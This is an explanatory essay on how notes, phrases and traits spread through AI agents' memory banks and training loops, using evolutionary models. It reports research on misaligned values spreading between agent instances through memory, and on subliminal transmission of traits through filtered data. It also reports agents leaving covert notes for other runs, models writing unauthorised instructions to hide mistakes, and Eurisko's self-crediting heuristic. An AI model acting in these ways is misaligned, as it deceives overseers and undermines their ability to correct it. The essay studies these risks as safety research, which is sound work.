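Agents can revise more than their memory. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise its entire harness, the layer of instructions and tools around a model, while playing *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*. The harness has four parts: a system prompt with general instructions, sub-agents for particular jobs, skills (reusable routines, often code) and a memory.

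After a fixed number of steps, the same model takes on the role of a "Refiner" and searches the recent record of play for failures, such as walking in circles. It then makes four passes:

- It rewrites the system prompt.
- It creates, edits and deletes sub-agents.
- It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs faulty code.
- It adds memories, updates stale ones and lowers the importance of those about places the agent has left.

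The game never restarts, so a revised part takes effect in the situation that led to the revision.

On *Emerald*, Gemini 3 Pro's median run with a self-refining harness reached all 31 milestones for $130, while a bare harness reached 98% for $215. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20% with the bare harness and only 3% to 13% with the self-refining versions.

The improvement within a run looks more like repair than selection. At first, the agent's best navigation skills took routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible, and repairs soon cut the excess to below 10%. The agent never called most of the skills it wrote, and most of its calls went to a small set. This is unequal use, as when a router selects four of its sixteen adapters more often than the rest. It becomes culling when the Refiner deletes sub-agents that the agent hasn't used productively.

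Reproduction begins when a later run starts from an earlier run's harness. Karten and colleagues loaded the skills, sub-agents and memories of a successful run into new ones. This selected whole harnesses, so an entry the agent had never used was copied as many times as the skill responsible for the success. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads in a similar way, because it lies beside a useful one.

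Agents didn't always keep using the parts they inherited. In the *Red* runs that continued refining, only about 6% of sub-agent calls went to inherited sub-agents, although the new ones that replaced them worked less well. The agents made only a handful of sub-agent calls, and the paper is inconsistent about how these runs compared with runs from scratch. Its main text describes them as more efficient, while an appendix describes them as worse.

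An earlier project by the same group, in which people helped refine the harness, shows how a memory can keep a mistake from being corrected. While trying to fly to a place the game doesn't allow as a destination, the agent wrote a tool for navigating the menu and saved a memory with the instruction to "trust its output". It then repeated the same faulty call 842 times during a stall of 1,003 turns. The memory may have prolonged the stall, but it only persisted and had no offspring.

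Later versions keep more of the evidence an auditor needs. *Prime Agent* (2026), which includes a Continual Harness, records what triggered each edit and keeps the old versions, so much of the ancestry graph already exists. Karten writes in a 2026 follow-up post, also titled *Continual Harness*, that the Refiner now rereads the raw record of play before it rewrites anything. The new version of an entry can therefore draw on the original events as well as the previous version.

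### Could influence-seeking values spread through memory?

The most serious worry about agent memory is that it could change what AI systems pursue. Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025) that an agent can in effect acquire new values while its weights stay the same. For example, if an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion, its old values will lead to different actions. This argument doesn't depend on selection, since a single agent can change its mind.

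*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published later that year by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, added a reason why some values might spread more than others. In its example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and writes a note to make later instances (other running copies) care more about the matter. An instance that cares about the distant future has a motive to write such notes, whereas one that cares only about its present task does not. Values that motivate an AI to influence later instances should therefore spread more, and many such values would be dangerous.

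Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative" because there were no clear examples. The argument depends on all three of Lewontin's conditions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Variation requires that some instances come to hold such values. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) had to produce them with special prompts, because current models don't generally pursue such goals.

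Das and colleagues ran the most direct test of heredity. In each of 20 scenarios, a first agent had a harmful or unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out, for instance because it lacked permission to delete files. It could write to a memory that a second agent would read. The second agent had an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task. They counted it as a success when the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out.

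The second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. When the prompt described only values and character, without any instruction to save or pursue a goal, the rate was 18%, ranging from 4% to 62% across ten models. In control runs without the special prompts, the second agent never took the harmful action. An automated search picked the prompts that worked best for each model and scenario, so the percentages show that goals can pass between instances but don't measure how often they would in normal use.

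Differences in reproduction remain untested. In one part of the study, up to 100 unrelated sessions came between the two agents. The goal kept nearly all its effect in five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, but those sessions could only add entries, not delete them. The experiment also counted harmful actions rather than new notes, and a second agent that obeys a note without writing another adds no generation to the lineage.

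A note written to influence later agents succeeds only if the search returns it, those agents follow it and the deletion rule leaves it in place. In one of the three cases where the goal faded, an intervening session judged the note malicious and wrote a warning against it. A plain note that helps with everyday work, or the "carry this lesson forward" note from the earlier example, might leave far more descendants without any long-term goal behind it. Strong selection for frequent copying could crowd out the notes serving long-term goals that Redwood Research worries about.

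Values could also become common without selection. Das and colleagues loaded the whole memory into every session, so one note could reach all later instances without being copied. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports a milder kind of spread. Agents trained to please a judge that favoured long answers stored their work, and later agents with an unbiased judge also wrote at length. The bias didn't appear in every system, and it passed mainly through the content of the memories rather than the search, which suggests heredity more than selection. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe how harmless memories that build up over many tasks can affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones, which doesn't require any memory to be copied more than another.

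Das and colleagues cite examples from outside such experiments. In July 2026, they report, agents in OpenAI's security tests used a package registry as a message board, leaving notes that agents in other runs read and built on. They also cite OpenAI models that wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work, including instructions to conceal mistakes. Attackers can plant entries that make an agent copy them onwards, but these cases involved no attacker. The cases make it more plausible that heredity occurs outside the laboratory, though nobody has shown that the notes spread because of the values behind them.

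Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work against their developers. It still considers the outcome "quite unlikely right now", because current systems are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. As an example of traits spreading in public use, it cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The case shows a trait becoming common, but not whether it left more descendants than its rivals.

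To test Redwood Research's argument directly, researchers could start many copies of a memory bank with two sets of values. The sets would be alike except that only one would give an agent a reason to influence later instances. Special prompts would set these values in the first session only. Ordinary agents would then read, write and delete entries for several generations under the bank's normal rules. If the argument is right, more agents will end up with the influence-seeking values, and those agents will write more notes that pass the values on.

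## Auditing data that passes from model outputs into later training

When an agent writes a new note, its input contains old notes that an auditor can list as candidate parents. An auditor has no such list for a phrase in training data. The phrase passes from a training set into a model's outputs, people or programs keep some of those outputs, and a developer trains on what they kept. Copies of the phrase may turn up years later in another developer's data.

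What counts as a descendant depends on the fragment. For a phrase, the removal test means retraining the model without the earlier occurrences. This is usually too expensive for a large model, but an auditor can do it with a small one, or compare models trained before and after the phrase entered the data. A long passage that reappears word for word needs less proof, because coincidence is unlikely. A statistical pattern, such as a tendency to overuse the number 7, has no separate copies to count, so it is easier to treat each dataset as the individual and measure how strongly it shows the pattern.

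If the developer starts every round of training from the same base model, a trait can pass from one round to the next only through the data. The trait can also pass through the weights if the developer continues from the latest model.

| Loop | What decides which outputs return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs replace the old data, unfiltered | Chance, and the way the model picks its words | Drift, plus biased copying |
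| Outputs join the old data, unfiltered | The same | Much weaker drift |
| Only outputs that score well return | A reward or a user's choice | Selection |
| Developers collect text from the web | Authors, editors, search engines and filters | Selection is possible but hard to show |

### How rare words disappear

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that the simplest unfiltered loop is identical to the standard model of drift in population genetics. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the model generates M words at random in the same proportions, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is

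(1 − p)^M.

Take a dataset of 10,000 words in which one word occurs once. The chance that it is missing from the next 10,000 words is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. Once it is missing, no later model in the chain can learn it. Words with more copies are safer, but not for ever:

| Copies at the start | Lost after one generation | Lost within ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
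| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 30 | Practically never | 0.6% |

Nothing in this process favours common words, and the expected number of copies of each word stays the same. Words that started with one copy and survived ten generations must therefore have multiplied, to about six copies each on average. Someone who looked only at the survivors would see steady growth and could easily mistake it for selection.

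*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of loss widely known as model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare parts of its data. In the late stage, its outputs become much less varied and no longer look much like the original data. Shumailov and colleagues name finite sampling as the main cause, with smaller contributions from models that can't represent the data exactly and from imperfect training.

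They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. It then generated a dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model, and so on. Later models predicted real articles less well. They wrote more of the text that the first model considered likely, along with some that it would never have produced. When every generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. (The models in that run also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison isn't clean.)

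Drift can't be the whole explanation, because these models didn't pick words at random. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so common phrases had more descendants per copy than rare ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found another departure from drift. They trained two models with seven billion weights for ten generations, restarting from the same base each time. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%, roughly as expected from drift. But irregular verb forms fell by 43%, as the models replaced "wrung" with "wringed", and verbs became more regular in German too. Drift has no preferred direction, whereas a model that tends to regularise what it learns is a biased copier, and its effect belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

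### Keeping the original data

If developers add each new batch to the old data instead of replacing it, a rare word can't vanish from the pool. Its share also drifts much less. Suppose that every batch has M words, like the original dataset, and that each model reproduces the proportions of the whole pool. The first new batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the variance that drift adds to the word's share is at most

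(p(1 − p)/M) × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …).

The sum in the second bracket never exceeds 0.645, so the total drift in this loop, however long it runs, is smaller than the drift in a single generation of replacement.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the corresponding result for trained models. Error grew with the number of generations when synthetic data replaced the original data, but stayed below a fixed limit when synthetic data accumulated alongside it, both in a mathematical model and in experiments with several kinds of network.

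The result is disputed. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", for which Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions. In one sense, a model has collapsed once extra data no longer improves it, even if it hasn't lost any phrases. An auditor of fragments needs a narrower measure, the share of rare material that remains after each generation.

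Data also goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from faulty copying, since a perfect copy of last year's text can be wrong about this year.

### When somebody picks the outputs

Several popular image generators show users four pictures to choose from. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users of the Midjourney generator chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers repeatedly train on such choices. In their mathematical model, the generator offers K options, and the user picks option x with a probability proportional to its weight v(x). The weight is e raised to the power of a reward, which represents how much people like x. The next generator learns to reproduce the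 picks.

When K is very large, the share of x in the next generation is

p′(x) = p(x)v(x)/v̄,

where v̄ is the average weight. This is the selection formula used earlier for the memory bank, with v in the role of fitness. With few options the effect is weaker, because the user can choose only among the pictures on the screen. If 10% of the outputs are of type A, and A has twice the weight of everything else, its average share changes as follows:

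| Options per request | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | 23% | 32% | 44% |
| Very many | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(v)/v_max,

where v_max is the highest weight available. For very large K, the Price equation gives the exact rise, Var(v)/v̄. Its transmission term is zero because the proof assumes that every generator learns the picks perfectly. Both expressions depend on the variance, so selection slows down as the outputs become alike. In the long run only the outputs with the highest weight remain.

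In one experiment, a generator of small photographs in ten classes made 50,000 pictures each round, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred pictures that a classifier considered likely to show a plane, the generator produced almost only planes within ten rounds.

Under a second reward, the simulated user preferred pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Godfrey-Smith calls this a correlated response, as when a phrase spreads because it tends to occur in long notes. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, they replaced the variation that selection removed, so the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

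Later studies change who does the choosing:

- *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the shift towards planes and then added malicious users. A limited amount of real data didn't protect the generator from them.
- *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that choosing by several different rewards can maintain a stable mixture of types.
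- *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change in response to the outputs, so the fitness of an output depends on what earlier models made people used to.
- *The Alignment Game* (2025) has a model's owner and the public choose in turn. Depending on how far their preferences agree, the outputs converge on what both like, settle on a compromise, or follow the public's taste within limits set by the owner.

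### Which filters select, and for what

A filter can discard a lot of text without selecting for anything. Guo and colleagues compared three versions of their ten-generation loop, which kept all the outputs, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated best. The larger model rated passages on whether they were consistent, could be summarised faithfully and contained recoverable answers to questions. The researchers measured how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Both filters removed the same amount, so the difference between their scores must come from which outputs they removed.

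The score used to filter model outputs can affect how diverse later outputs are. In *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026), six generations of Llama-3.1-8B learned from each other's outputs. A filter based on the probabilities a model assigned to each text had no significant effect on diversity. A filter based on how unpredictable the text itself was gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences and 19% less repetition. Unpredictable text isn't necessarily true or useful, so this filter would need a separate quality check.

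The evidence that training loops amplify character traits is weaker. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery and a tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the outputs, and repeated this for several generations. The trait usually stayed constant or faded. In 270 trials with generated documents, it grew clearly stronger in only 12. Small changes could reverse the result. With 24 examples in the first training set, optimism grew in some runs, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth generation. When traits grew, the text usually got worse, and in one case it became rows of lucky emojis.

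Those loops had no filter that favoured the trait. In another experiment, Roe and colleagues added a preference by training each model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. The traits then grew reliably, but only if each model continued from the last one's weights, which carried over what earlier rounds had added. When every generation started afresh, the growth mostly disappeared, even though the preference was the same.

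### Publication and a nonsense phrase

Text on the web is selected at several stages rather than by a single score. Authors choose which drafts to publish, search rankings determine which pages people see, and developers filter which pages enter a training set. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered, and an estimate that such text became about four times as common in top search results between 2023 and 2025. If people copy mainly from the top results, a high rank gives a phrase more descendants. But AI text could also have become more common in top results just because it became more common across the web.

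Riis analyses two ways in which publication might shape text. If people publish whatever is typical, the record loses long-range structure until looking further back in a text no longer helps to predict the next word. If they publish what meets a standard, such as correctness, more structure survives. But this selection also has a drawback, because a record that contains only finished proofs is poor material for learning how to find a proof, even though it is good for learning what one looks like.

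The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, has an unusually well-documented history. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software used to digitise them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.

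Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell's team thinks it most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. By April 2025, the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

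The experiment shows that the phrase got into the weights, but not how many of the 22 papers got it from a model. The prompts came from the papers where the phrase began, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would write it for an ordinary user. The phrase also has at least two origins. Each new mistranslation from Farsi adds an occurrence that wasn't copied from an earlier one, and the earliest Iranian papers appeared before GPT-3.

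Retraction Watch (2025) describes another route, through paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality articles. Investigators of scientific fraud treat the phrase as a sign of a mill. Most of the first papers they found had authors from Iran, and one matched an advertisement in Farsi for authorship. If a mill reuses old text, it copies the phrase along with the paragraph around it.

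Showing that the phrase had an advantage would require evidence that it left more descendants than comparable phrases because of something about the phrase itself. "Scanning electron microscopy" is far more common, so the nonsense version clearly didn't outcompete it. The nonsense version may have had a small advantage in sounding technical enough to get past reviewers. An Elsevier journal at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but the publisher later issued a correction. An automated screening tool now works against the phrase by flagging papers that contain it, while news stories about it have added many new copies to the web.

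On present evidence, accident explains this phrase's spread better than an advantage does. Digitisation must have produced many false phrases, and people investigate only the ones that spread. Looking only at the words that survived ten generations of drift would mislead in the same way. A fairer test would collect false phrases from column breaks in old journals, whether or not they later spread, and count how often each appears in later papers and web pages. If this phrase has spread no further than the luckiest of several thousand would by chance, no advantage is needed to explain it.

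### Passages that appear many times

Repetition in training data affects how much text a model copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training set. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a small part of the data accounts for most of the repetition, and that a model is more likely to memorise a passage the more often it occurs.

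This gives common passages an evolutionary advantage only if output rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. If a passage with twice as many copies comes out twice as often, every copy has the same number of descendants on average, and only drift remains. Suppose instead that output rises with the square of the number of copies, and one passage starts with 20 copies and another with 10. The ratio between them grows from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256 over three rounds. A passage could take over this way because of its head start, regardless of its content, so in Godfrey-Smith's terms its success would depend very little on intrinsic traits.

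Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing the duplicates. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4, another on a version without near-identical documents, and a third on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens. The models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

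Deduplication reduced memorisation less in Pythia, a family of public models with versions trained on original and deduplicated data. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the largest model had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, and that the deduplicated versions had memorised only slightly less. Those versions went through their smaller dataset one and a half times, which may have cancelled part of the benefit. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) attributes the small difference to a deduplication method that was too coarse.

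Even finer methods miss some copies, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes of text will be imperfect. Missed copies could matter more over repeated rounds of training than in one. A filter that removes only exact repeats leaves reworded ones, so phrases that models tend to paraphrase would keep more of their copies than phrases they repeat word for word. This is a prediction, since none of these studies followed deduplication over several generations.

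### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Deduplication and phrase searches work on visible text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
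2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students often named the teacher's animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, while the open model Qwen2.5-7B picked up only some animals.

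Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the set-up. They trained Qwen students through adapters of different ranks, using numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. The students mentioned a wolf in 9% of answers before training. After training, they did so in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The rank 32 figure fell to 13% when the researchers removed the model's default system prompt before asking. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without an adapter in a much smaller model, so adapters make it easier to produce but aren't essential.

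Cloud and colleagues had concluded that teacher and student must share a base model or be closely matched in behaviour. They also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from it. Tang and colleagues tested the limits of this by varying what the two models had in common. They counted the runs in which the student's preference ended up stronger than in every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers:

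| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

This happened in 774 runs even when the architectures differed, whereas chance would seldom produce more than 229. The effect therefore does not require a shared base, but it is usually tiny without one. Such traits probably pass on much less faithfully on the open web, where many unrelated models contribute text, than within one developer's family of models.

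### What the numbers carry

Part of the hidden signal is how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies and drew numbers at random to match them, producing artificial lists whose order carried no information. In the Pythia models, these lists transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. In the OLMo models, another open family, they transmitted only 5% to 36%, so something else carries most of the signal there. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 70% of the signal.

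A table of frequencies with no reference to owls can thus pass on a liking for owls, though the offspring may not have exactly the same liking. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that related preferences also rose, often by more than the teacher's own preference. This is still heredity by Godfrey-Smith's loose standard, but testing only for the original trait would underestimate it.

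*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models in three lineages. In each lineage, only the first teacher was trained on text about owls. Every later model was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers to questions about animals, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. With only three lineages, two of them chosen because the filter had passed most of the teacher's output, the results don't show how often such a trait would survive in general.

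Between the first and the tenth generation, the rate fell by about 10% per step. Treating this rate as the share of carriers gives a fidelity f of roughly 0.9. By the threshold for heredity, a preference for owls would then persist only if it gave its carriers about 11% more descendants than other models. The experiment gave the preference no advantage, so it shows inheritance without selection.

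The trait could also be present when the answers gave no sign of it. With the default system prompt removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When Vo and colleagues took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the base model and added it to the base model's activity, the base model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

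Vo and colleagues' filter removed far more output from some teachers than from others, which would matter more in a shared training set. Eight teachers, trained in the same way except for random choices, all named owls in every answer about animals. But the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers kept writing words where only numbers belonged. One lineage that began with such a teacher lost the trait at once. If all eight had contributed equal amounts of output to one dataset, the teacher with the highest pass rate would have supplied 65 times as much of the filtered data as the teacher with the lowest. A filter that removes every visible mention of a trait could therefore favour models that transmit the trait without mentioning it. The study kept its lineages separate, so this has yet to be tested with mixed data.

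## Judging whether the selection works against the system

Selection on fragments improves performance in some pipelines, and lowers it or makes no difference in others. The effect depends on the relation between how often a fragment is copied and how useful it is. When an agent stores only answers that pass a strict check, for example, the notes that lead to correct answers leave more descendants, which saves the operator some of the work of improving the agent.

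### Usefulness as the trait

An auditor can put usefulness itself into the Price equation as the trait. Let u be the minutes that a note saves per job, which the auditor finds by running the same jobs with and without it. The selection term is then

Cov(w, u)/w̄.

In a bank where half the notes save two minutes each and the rest save nothing, the average saving is one minute. If the useful notes leave 1.5 descendants each and the useless ones 0.5, and every copy is exact, the average rises to 1.5 minutes. If both kinds leave one descendant each, it stays at one minute. If the useless notes leave 1.5 and the useful ones 0.5, it falls to half a minute.

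All three relationships occur in practice. Selection by score improved Zhang, Ye and colleagues' adapters. The deletions in Kumaresan's system probably had little to do with merit. Deleting memory entries based on an unreliable judge's evaluations made two of Xiong and colleagues' agents less accurate.

Measuring usefulness note by note can mislead when notes overlap. If a bank holds ten copies of a correct rule about refunds, removing any one of them doesn't hurt performance, so each copy seems useless even though the agent needs the rule. A safer test is to run two copies of the whole pipeline from the same starting state, one with its normal copying rules and one that picks parents at random. If the random version performs better after several generations, and the result holds in repeat runs, selection is working against the system.

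### Selection within and between systems

Operators also copy whole agents, usually the ones that do well. Whether this removes a note that makes an agent worse depends on how fast the note spreads inside each agent's memory bank. The Price equation can separate the effect of copying agents from the effect of spread within their memory banks.

Number the agents k, and give them banks of equal size. Let Z_k be the share of agent k's notes that carry some trait, and let W_k be the number of clones the agent leaves. Treating agents as the individuals gives

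ΔZ̄ = Cov(W_k, Z_k)/W̄ + E(W_kΔZ_k)/W̄.

The last term contains everything that happens inside the agents, including selection among their notes. Applying the Price equation again within agent k splits it up:

W_kΔZ_k = Cov_k(w, z) + E_k(wΔz),

where w counts a note's descendants in all of the agent's clones. Substituting this into the equation for agents gives three terms:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(W_k, Z_k)/W̄ + E(Cov_k(w, z))/W̄ + E(wΔz)/W̄.

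From left to right, they measure selection between agents, selection among the notes within agents, and imperfect transmission.

Suppose ten customer-service agents each have a bank of notes. Some notes, called carriers here, tell the agent to restate every request in full and to carry this lesson forward. Within each bank, carriers leave twice as many descendants as other notes, and all copies are exact. But the long replies annoy customers, so agents with more carriers complete fewer jobs. Each month the operator replaces all ten agents with clones, and the number of clones of each agent is proportional to the jobs it completed.

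| | Five agents with many carriers | Five agents with few carriers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers at the start | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Jobs completed | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Clones per agent | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Carriers in the clones | 75% | 33% | 50% |

The operator has favoured the better agents, so six now have few carriers and four have many. Carriers have still risen from 40% to 50% of all notes, because selection within agents added 14 percentage points while selection between them removed only 4. If performance keeps falling at the same rate as carriers spread, the agents will complete 67.5% of their jobs in the second month, 60% in the third and 51% in the fourth. An operator who checked only whether the best agents were getting the most clones would miss this problem.

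To stop the rise in the first month, the operator would have to make no more than 16% of the clones from the carrier-heavy agents. Cloning in proportion to performance would keep their share that low only if they completed less than a fifth as many jobs as the other agents.

Selection between agents also requires the agents to differ. If all ten agents used one shared bank, Z_k would be the same for each, the covariance between agents would be zero, and choosing which agents to clone could not slow the carriers down.

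### Short mitochondrial genomes in yeast

Baker's yeast has a natural version of this conflict. A normal cell contains many copies of a mitochondrial genome about 80,000 base pairs long, which it needs for respiration. Some mutant genomes have lost nearly all of this sequence and consist of one short stretch, sometimes under 1,000 base pairs, repeated many times. A cell with only such genomes can't respire. It can live by fermenting sugar, but it grows slowly and forms small colonies, which the geneticist Boris Ephrussi named "petites" in the 1940s. It doesn't grow on glycerol, which yeast can't ferment.

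Yet when a cell with certain of these short genomes mates with a normal cell, almost all the descendants may be petites. The usual explanation is that the short genomes are rich in sites where copying begins, so the cell copies them more often than complete ones. The short genomes spread within cells even though they harm the cells.

The growth conditions determine which effect is stronger. On glycerol, selection between cells removes the petites. On sugar they survive, and mating carries their genomes into new lines of cells. Without mating, a short genome stays in its own line, which competes with faster-growing lines. Similarly, when agents exchange notes, a note that harms its own agent can still spread through other agents' banks.

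### A heuristic that took the credit

Programs that change their own parts have run into related problems since the 1970s. One of the earliest was Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields from number theory to the design of toy navies. Every concept and heuristic had a "Worth" score of up to 1,000. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recalls that one of the first heuristics his program created, H59, soon scored 999. After some study, he found that it scored so high because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture.

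Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different account, in which the heuristic looked for existing concepts with high scores and wrote its own name in the slot for their creator. In both accounts, the fault arose because heuristics could write to the records the program used to judge them. Adding a safeguard was difficult because heuristics could also change the safeguard's code. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest couldn't modify.

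The score could have affected reproduction, since Eurisko tried to make new versions of heuristics with a record of success. But neither account mentions any offspring of H59, so the case is better evidence that a measure of usefulness can fail than that a useless heuristic can multiply.

In other cases, Eurisko's selection worked well. The program once loosened a heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never was, so Eurisko deleted the new version and kept a new heuristic against making such changes. The program also designed the fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Lenat took 60% of the credit for that win, partly because he had removed mistakes from the results each morning.

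Agents that rate their own memories have a similar weakness. If an agent reports which retrieved lessons were relevant, and those reports affect what the memory bank keeps, a lesson that contains an instruction to report it as relevant would tend to be kept even if it helped no one.

### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Ray (1991) wanted to observe evolution without choosing its direction, so his system, Tierra, set no task. It began with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a shared memory. Copying errors produced variation, and the programs competed for space and processor time.

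Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a typical run. The one Ray describes in detail was 45 instructions long and had no code for copying itself, so it couldn't reproduce alone. To reproduce, it searched nearby, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, for a matching piece of code and ran the copying code of an 80-instruction neighbour.

Tierra's memory protection let programs read and run the code in each other's memory but not write to it. The parasite could therefore use its host's code without damaging it, and because it had less code of its own to copy, it could reproduce faster.

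The parasites' success was also limited because they needed hosts nearby and did worse when hosts became rare. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. In Ray's account, programs in some later communities could reproduce only in cooperating groups, which a new kind of cheat then invaded. Parasites also helped keep the population diverse. Tierra shows that parasites can evolve without anyone designing or even rewarding them. But it had no purpose for them to frustrate, so it doesn't show how much such evolution would harm a working system.

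The closest parallel in an AI pipeline is a fragment that benefits from another fragment's usefulness. A useless note benefits this way if the search often returns it with a good one and the agent stores a result that includes something from both.

### Freeloading rules and Baum's market

John Holland's classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s on, had this problem with shared credit. A classifier is a rule that posts a message when it finds certain other messages on a common board. Each rule has a strength score and bids part of it for the right to post. The system transfers the winners' bids to the rules whose messages they responded to, and adds any outside reward to the scores of the rules active at that moment. A genetic algorithm then copies and recombines the rules with the highest scores and deletes those with the lowest.

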